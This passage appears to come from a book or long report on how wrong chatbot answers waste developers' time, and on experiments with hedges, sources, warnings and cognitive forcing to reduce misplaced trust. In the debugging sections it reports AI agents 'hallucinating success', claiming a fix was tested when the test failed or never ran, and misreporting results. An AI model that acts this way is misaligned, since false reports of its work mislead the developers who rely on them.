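Logs can mislead because the most frequent messages often describe an effect of the fault. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes an ITBench-AA incident in which a program had seven different alerts about high error rates because someone had taken servers offline. A model that reads only the alerts could reasonably blame the program. A developer who pastes a single error message into a chatbot, as Maya did, gives it even less information.

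A model may also claim to have tested a fix successfully when the test failed or was never run. Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley labelled the failures in 310 recorded runs of agents on ITBench, and one of their failure types is "hallucinating success". This kind of false lead can waste the most time, because the developer may skip the test that would have exposed the fault. The fault can then reappear weeks later, when nobody remembers the change.

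### Programmers caught in loops

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) recorded programmers following wrong advice. They gave 25 volunteers up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs written in Eiffel. Ten of the volunteers could consult GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, and the other fifteen had no AI. Nobody could search the web. A program prover checked mathematically whether each attempted fix made the code meet its specification.

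The group without AI solved more tasks correctly and got fewer wrong. No one with access to the model solved the hardest task. The recordings showed what Huang and colleagues call "hallucination loops", in which the model suggests a wrong fix, the prover rejects it, and the programmer keeps adjusting it without success. The model couldn't produce a correct fix for the two hardest tasks, and after several rounds participants usually still didn't understand the fault.

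One participant on the hardest task received the right fix, but it was in a list with several irrelevant ones. The participant tried them one at a time and gave up before reaching the correct one. The model did not indicate which suggestion was most likely to work.

The participants got stuck even though they all had a quick and reliable test in the prover. A failed test showed that a particular fix was wrong, but not whether the diagnosis was also wrong or the code just needed another small change. In the cost model, v depends on how soon the developer gives up the diagnosis, so testing each fix quickly isn't enough to keep v low.

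Novices solved more tasks with the model than without it, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Among programmers who had the model, the experienced ones sent it 4.9 prompts on average, compared with 25 for the others. Huang and colleagues think experts can often tell when a suggestion won't lead to a solution.

The study is too small to show that AI makes debugging worse. Four more people signed up for the AI group but didn't come, and the model had probably seen much less Eiffel than Python in training. The study also compared developers who had the model with developers who didn't, so it can't separate the time lost to wrong advice from the time saved by good advice. To measure v directly, researchers would have to give randomly chosen developers a wrong diagnosis and compare their times with those of developers who got none.

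Even correct explanations may help less than they seem to. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers debugged Python code using either the standard error messages or versions rewritten by a language model. They preferred the rewritten messages in some respects, but didn't reliably fix more faults, work faster or need fewer attempts with them.

### Habits that limit the loss

The easiest protection is to reproduce the fault before changing anything, using the same input every time. Maya tried exports of different sizes, so a small one that happened to work looked like progress. If she had used the same large report for every test, she would have seen that nothing had changed.

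Before trying a fix, it also helps to ask what observation would refute the diagnosis. If the database client was closing the connection, a large export should have failed on the server too. Maya could have checked this in five minutes at the start. A developer can ask the chatbot to suggest such a test, since the result comes from the program. Asking this question first also makes it harder to explain away a failed fix. If a restart is supposed to make the setting work, a failure after the restart should count fully against the diagnosis.

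Any function, option or package that a chatbot names should appear in the official documentation or the source code, and asking the chatbot whether it exists doesn't replace checking there. A package that exists may still be unsafe, because an attacker may have registered the name, so it is also worth checking who publishes it and how long it has been available.

A time limit caps v. With a limit of 20 minutes, the model's help breaks even when its diagnosis is right 31% of the time. The limit has to be longer than it usually takes to confirm a correct diagnosis, or the developer will abandon correct ones too. The limit is easier to keep if the developer sets it before starting, since after an hour of work the next attempt often seems likely to succeed.

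When the time is up, the developer should undo the changes, because any left in place, such as Maya's upgrade, can cause new faults. Starting a new conversation is also better than continuing the old one. Huang and colleagues saw participants mislead the model by including their own guess in the question, for example by telling it that the specification was at fault. The researchers recommend giving the model both the code and the prover's output, and asking for a list of changes instead of a rewritten program.

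### METR's trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known measurement of AI's effect on developers' speed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

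The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

False leads may have contributed to the slowdown, but the trial didn't measure their effect separately. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, though this doesn't show how much time they lost, since rejecting a bad suggestion may take seconds. Most reported making major changes to clean up the AI's code. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. The researchers' labels for the screen recordings had no category for following a wrong diagnosis, so that time would be spread over prompting, testing and reading. The paper reports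 evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including unreliable AI output, the size of the projects and how well the developers already knew them.

The result also reflects tools from early 2025. In a follow-up, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the original trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
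| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates suggest AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger.

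Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured speedups. A developer who wants to know how much time false leads take would do better to record it than to rely on memory.

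### What developers say about AI and debugging

Debugging is one of the main uses of AI in programming. Stack Overflow's latest developer survey received 30,903 responses (Stack Overflow, 2026). *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 61% of those who develop with AI use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already in service. This division seems sensible given the figures from ITBench-AA. Developers can usually test a wrong diagnosis easily on their own machines, but a test in a live system may interrupt the service for everyone who uses it.

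When asked how far they trust AI output, 48% of respondents said they trust it when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks. Stack Overflow counts every answer that expresses some trust and reports a rise from 31% in 2025 to 87% a year later, but the answer options changed between the two surveys. Someone who trusts only what they can verify might well have chosen a less trusting answer in 2025.

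ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% of respondents to the 2025 survey had a problem with AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and that 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. Almost-right answers are the most likely to start a loop of repeated fixes, because another small change always seems worth trying. These figures do not measure how much time developers lost. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also notes that respondents choose to take part, so they may not represent developers in general.

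### False bug reports

A false lead can also waste the time of people who never asked a chatbot anything. Volunteers maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In 2019, the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026, to try to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

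Many of the bad reports came from people using AI. The project wrote in a notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Like the accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, the scheme rewarded guessing, because a valid report could earn money and the sender of a false one lost almost nothing.

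The maintainers had to investigate a convincing report before they could reject it. Suppose one report in 20 is valid and each false one takes an hour to reject. The maintainers then spend 19 hours on false reports for every real flaw. Better-written false reports take longer to refute.

According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg also knows of over 100 useful AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. The share of AI-generated reports that are nonsense is unknown. A sender who reproduces the flaw before reporting it spares the maintainers most of the work.

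### When agents run the code themselves

Many developers now use agents that edit and run programs on their own. When an agent calls a function that doesn't exist, it gets the error message and can correct the mistake before the developer sees it. In those cases, the false lead uses computing time instead of the developer's time.

To measure how much running the code helps, Daxerer and colleagues compared agents that had only the source code of the rewritten programs with agents told to gather evidence by running the programs or stepping through them in a debugger.

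| Model | Faults found from source code alone | Faults found when told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Luna 6 | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% | 99.2% |

The tools removed more than 60% of the remaining errors for Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, but the agents took 5.3 to 7.7 times as long and cost 3.4 to 5.0 times as much. In the cost model, with v at 90, Luna 6's gain of 2.1 percentage points saves an average of 2.8 minutes per fault, so the extra checking is worth the wait only if it takes less time than that per fault. When the tools were optional, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 kept most or all of the benefit, mainly by running short scripts. Luna 6, Qwen 3.8 and Sol 6.1 each used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs.

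Running code helps only if the model can use what it learns. In an earlier test that Daxerer and colleagues cite, direct access to a debugger lowered the success rate of repairs from 67.9% to 25.7%. Longer investigations aren't necessarily better. Tokenfeed reports that on ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%. These are different models, so the extra steps may not have caused Gemini's lower score, but they weren't enough for it to match GPT-5.5.

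Errors survive when they don't cause a visible failure where the agent is working. An agent with Maya's problem might add the invented option and then test it by running a large export on the server. The export would succeed because it wouldn't go through the proxy. The agent would accurately report that the export had succeeded, but wrongly conclude that the option had fixed the fault.

A fix can also pass every test without removing the fault. Huang and colleagues call this overfitting, and their extreme example is a program that just returns the expected result for each tested case. An agent that sees only those cases cannot notice the problem. Malicious packages can also go unnoticed, because they install without an error and the developer may never see their names.

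Agents can also misreport their results. A developer can guard against this by asking for the exact command and its output, then repeating the original failing case under the same conditions. For Maya, that means requesting the same large report from a browser.

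## What reduces misplaced trust

A developer can test a chatbot's diagnosis of a bug by running the program, but someone reading a confident answer about a drug or a law usually has no similar test. Researchers have tried to help such readers by rewording answers, adding evidence, or making people think before they see an answer. Microsoft (2024) calls the goal "appropriate reliance", meaning that users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

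### Lower trust or better discrimination

A remedy can make people trust everything a chatbot writes a little less, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Both reduce overreliance, but the first also leads people to disregard some correct answers.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A trusting reader accepts 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, much like the participants in Shaw and Nave's first study. A wary reader accepts half as many of each. A discerning reader accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones.

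| | Trusting | Wary | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 36 | 72 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 44 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 18% | 10% |

The wary reader gave up 36 correct answers to avoid 8 wrong ones, and the answers they accepted were as likely to be wrong as the trusting reader's. In a study that measured only overreliance, the wary reader would still score as well as the discerning one.

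This kind of wariness isn't worthwhile even when errors do serious harm. If an accepted right answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong answer loses L points and a rejected answer scores 0, the trusting reader scores 72 − 16L and the wary reader scores half that, 36 − 8L. Half is better only when the trusting reader's score is negative, and then ignoring the chatbot, which scores 0, is better still. The discerning reader scores 72 − 8L, which stays positive until L reaches 9.

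If readers look up every answer they reject, the disadvantage of wariness becomes the extra time it takes. The wary reader must look up 56 answers and the discerning reader 20, and both still end up with 8 errors.

### Hedged answers

Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". The advice draws on a 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web for help. Some had no AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. Those who saw AI answers were split into three groups. The first saw no hedges, the second saw a first-person hedge at the start of half the answers, and the third saw an impersonal hedge, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like", at the start of half.

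| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with no hedges. But the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the evidence for preferring the first person is weaker than it looks in the table. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

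The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge contained no information about whether the answer was right, but it could still prompt people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also seem to have become more careful in general. When a wrong answer had no hedge, they got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. The AI was so unreliable that people did best without it, so extra caution was bound to help in this study.

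A hedge, like a confident tone, is informative in itself only if it tracks accuracy. If the chatbot that gets 80 of 100 questions right hedges half its answers at random, the hedged and unhedged answers are both right 80% of the time. If it instead hedges 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the 80 right ones, the hedged answers are right 40% of the time and the others 93%. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar benefit when they simulated wording that matched a model's internal confidence.

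Misplaced hedges can do harm because people may take them very seriously. When Zhou and colleagues let people either rely on an answer or look it up, people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so only the large differences mean much. In the medical experiment, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that began with a first-person hedge, perhaps because a detailed answer followed.

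Some people also distrust too much confidence. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a master's thesis with 24 participants. Confident answers seemed more credible overall, but one participant lost trust "immediately" when the chatbot was too assertive.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a hedge based on the model's own probabilities. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the US law school entrance test and to count the beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice alone, a second saw it with the words the model had given a low probability highlighted, a third saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify the information, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the conclusion.

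The table covers the logic questions on which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Disclaimer added | 71% | 44% |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting mostly made people more wary. They followed bad advice less often, but they also seem to have followed good advice less often, and the ratio of good to bad advice they followed didn't improve significantly. They rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. They also gained more confidence from wrong decisions about the advice than from right ones.

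The problem may lie in the signal as well as in the readers. Token probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording, and nobody told participants how the researchers had chosen the highlighted words. The study therefore doesn't rule out that a better signal would help.

### Warnings on every answer

A new user can learn from a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" that errors happen. But the notice appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the user tell which ones are wrong.

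Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT's standard warning didn't change how far medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice.

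People who trust AI less don't necessarily accept fewer of its errors. The review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues that discredited AI as a source before people read false claims it had generated. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them as much as before.

The disclaimer in the study by Bo and colleagues did better. On the logic questions, it was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad. It was the same on all advice, so it couldn't have shown people which advice was bad, but it may have made them reread the argument, which contained what they needed to find the flaw. However, this result was one of many comparisons, with a p-value of 0.04 and no correction for the number of tests. The disclaimer also didn't improve the ratio for the bean jars, and people may stop noticing a warning they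 see every day.

Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that describing where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three domains. A chatbot could likewise warn that it often gets page numbers wrong, which would help because the warning would appear where errors are common. But someone has to find those weak points first, and repeat the work when a new model has different ones.

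Blanchard and colleagues think disclaimers give organisations limited legal protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations might help readers spot wrong answers by giving them something to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

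| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones in the top row because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the useful comparison is down each column.

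Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers, so they raised trust without helping people tell the two apart. Sources increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. The increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. When wrong answers came with both explanations and sources, people accepted them almost as often as when they came with neither.

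Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24% if they didn't. Even after opening a source, they usually accepted the wrong answer. They also spent about twice as long on questions where they clicked, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which makes this a favourable test. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and invented references would have the same effect. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong.

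Contradictions within explanations were a more natural warning sign. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

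Explanations may reduce misplaced trust when they make answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A worked sum can meet this condition, but an explanation of an invented historical fact usually can't, because the reader would have to look up every supporting detail too.

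### Tools for checking

A button that checks an answer against evidence makes verification easier than a list of links does. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested such buttons in an online experiment with 477 people who thought they were trying out a health assistant. Each person sent it a prompt and got back false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

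*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which some participants had no way to check a chatbot's answer and some saw only an icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a button to check the answer, which some could skip and others had to click before continuing. Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button.

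People who choose to check may already be more doubtful than those who don't, so their lower trust may not be entirely an effect of the button. Every answer in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always the right response, and the experiment can't show whether people would have kept trusting answers that the check confirmed.

*The Decision to Verify* used a browser extension to record the pages that 199 people opened while answering six questions. A chatbot had already suggested an answer to each, and half its suggestions were wrong. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere, but whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no significant difference. A tool that helps only after users become suspicious will therefore miss many of the people who need it.

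Checking also helps only if the check is more reliable than the original answer. In the same experiment, visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict higher accuracy, probably because search results on those questions were confusing. Consulting another AI source did predict higher accuracy. A second AI source may help with an error that only one chatbot makes, but not with one that several models share, as when three models all got Monica's car wrong in the film experiment.

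Asking the same chatbot follow-up questions rarely changes people's answers. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people submitted the same answer as before. Their confidence rose more often than it fell, partly because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

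In *The Decision to Verify*, people who generally trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Chatbot literacy, measured by people's ratings of how well they knew seven AI-related items, seemed closer to an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People with higher literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, and not significantly different when it was right. This is more hopeful than what Fernandes and colleagues found with logic questions, but it is a correlation based on people's ratings of their own knowledge.

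### A less friendly chatbot

Companies could also make chatbots less personable. Liao and Sundar varied how conversational the health assistant was, and people trusted the more conversational version more, despite its false claims. In the researchers' explanation, people are cautious partly because they stereotype machines as mechanical and incapable of judgment, and a conversational style makes them less likely to think of that stereotype.

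*The Decision to Verify* compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis, and offered to explore the topic further. After adjustment for other factors, the warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer.

Warmth's estimated effect on trust in correct answers was nearly as large as for wrong ones, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore probably raises trust in general, and removing it would lower trust in correct answers too. That may still be worthwhile for a health assistant, where a wrong answer can do serious harm. But it would lead users to distrust more correct answers from a reliable chatbot than from this one, which was wrong half the time.

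A neutral style can still be polite. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues review, Pak and colleagues report that a polite AI made users less susceptible to hallucinations.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think about a question instead of accepting the first answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists for this purpose. A doctor may also have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. An AI system can hold back its recommendation or ask users to commit to their own answer first. For example, someone who has already written "10 mg" has to notice that the chatbot's answer of "20 mg" is different.

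In a 2021 study of people making nutrition decisions with AI suggestions, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that people often found the most effective versions frustrating, complex or cumbersome, so a company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot has little reason to adopt them.

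Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of the risk of violence. The methods were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those most likely to accept an answer without examining it.

Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) tested forcing as a response to hallucinations from a language model. People used an AI assistant to write text based on documents, and the researchers had them read the source first, highlight the relevant passage or come up with their own answer. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites this work as evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse.

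The experiment by Bo and colleagues included forcing in every group, since all participants answered before they saw any advice. On logic questions, they still followed bad advice 56% of the time when it was given in its plain form and contradicted their own answer. Leaving out the conclusion added more forcing, because people had to work out what the advice implied. With the bean jars, this meant doing the last step of a calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. Apparently, many people decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort, whether the advice was good or bad.

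Bo and colleagues left out questions whose answers people either know or don't know, because they wanted participants to be able to reason about the advice. Many hallucinations concern such questions, and for these, forcing helps only if it leads the reader to look up the answer.

### How the remedies compare

The next table lists the experiments that measured acceptance of both right and wrong answers. It shows the change in acceptance, in percentage points, compared with answers without the remedy. The tasks differed, so the direction of each pair of numbers means more than small differences between rows.

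| Remedy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge, placed at random | −3 | −8 |
| Impersonal hedge, placed at random | −12 | −15 |
| Explanation | +11 | +5 |
| Sources | +6 | −10 |
| Explanation and sources | +13 | −1 |
| Highlighted words, logic questions | −14 | −18 |
| Disclaimer, logic questions | +5 | −12 |
| Conclusion left out, logic questions | −8 | −19 |

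Sources and the disclaimer widened the gap between the two rates, as did the combination of payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's reasoning experiment. The evidence is stronger for sources than for the disclaimer, because the disclaimer failed on its second task and sources give people something to check the answer against. Highlighting and the impersonal hedge mostly lowered trust, and explanations mostly raised it.

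These experiments overstate the benefit of lowering trust in everyday use, because about half of the AI's answers were wrong. With 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, highlighting would lead people to reject 7 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to 100 answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they would reject 11 more right answers and only 4 more wrong ones. The more accurate the chatbot, the better a remedy must help people tell right answers from wrong ones to be worth using.

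Explanations do better by the same calculation. With 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, they would lead people to accept about 9 more right answers and 1 more wrong one. That is a good trade for a trivia question but could be a bad one for a drug dose. Sources would lead people to accept about 5 more right answers and 2 fewer wrong ones, so they would help in both cases, provided that the links are real and at least some readers open them.
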